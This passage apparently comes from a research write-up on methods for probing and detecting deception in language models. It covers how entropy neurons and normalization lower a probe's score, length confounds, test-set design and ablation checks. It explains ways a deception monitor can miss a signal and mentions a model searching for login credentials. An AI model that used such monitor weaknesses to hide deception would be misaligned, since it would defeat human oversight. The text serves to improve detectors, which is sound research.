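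The case for controlling for the length of the residual stream is inferred from how entropy neurons work. Suppose a probe reads the final state after normalization. Before normalization, the state has length 10 and a component of 4 along the probe's direction, so the score is 4/10, or 0.40. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to both the state and the probe's direction. The length rises to 14.1 and the score falls to 0.28. If the threshold is 0.35, the probe no longer flags the state, even though the component along its direction is still 4.

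Rescaling each entry of the vector across the whole dataset, a common step in training probes, doesn't remove this effect, because individual replies still differ in length. A simple check is to train a classifier on length alone. If it separates honest replies from deceptive ones, the researcher should match the two sets on length and train the probe again.

To find which components produce a detector's signal, researchers should ablate components and let the normalization change, because measuring only direct effects on the logits misses entropy neurons. We don't know how much this matters for deception detectors.

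The test set should include honest answers that the model gives with little confidence. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered consistently, as did Hollinsworth and colleagues in their test with misleading hints. That makes it easier to establish what the model believes, but it removes the honest, uncertain answers that a detector might mistake for lies. The likelihood test suggests that this risk is real, since the instruction-pair probe scored 0.399 when the true answer was the less probable one. Answers copied correctly from a document would also be useful, because entropy neurons can make a model look unsure of them. The researcher should report separate false-positive rates for confident answers, uncertain answers, honest mistakes, fiction and role-play, because a low average can hide a high rate in one group.

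An intervention can then test whether the model uses what the detector reads, but the result needs careful interpretation. Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code while Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials. The model searched less because it recognized the danger and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but this time because the model went about the task in ordinary ways. A researcher who only strengthened or only weakened the feature, or who counted only how often the model searched, would have misunderstood what the feature does.

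Removing one direction may not be enough either. After Boxo and colleagues removed the direction their probe had found, they could train another probe on what was left, and they repeated this up to nearly 100 times in the larger models. A behaviour that survives the removal of one direction may depend on the others. Pandey also found that many attention heads respond both to a user's mistakes and to instructed lies, so changing those heads could affect the model's response to both. Researchers should therefore test several directions and strengths, and compare them with random directions of the same length. They should also check whether the model's false statement changes while its answers to neutral questions about the same fact stay the same.
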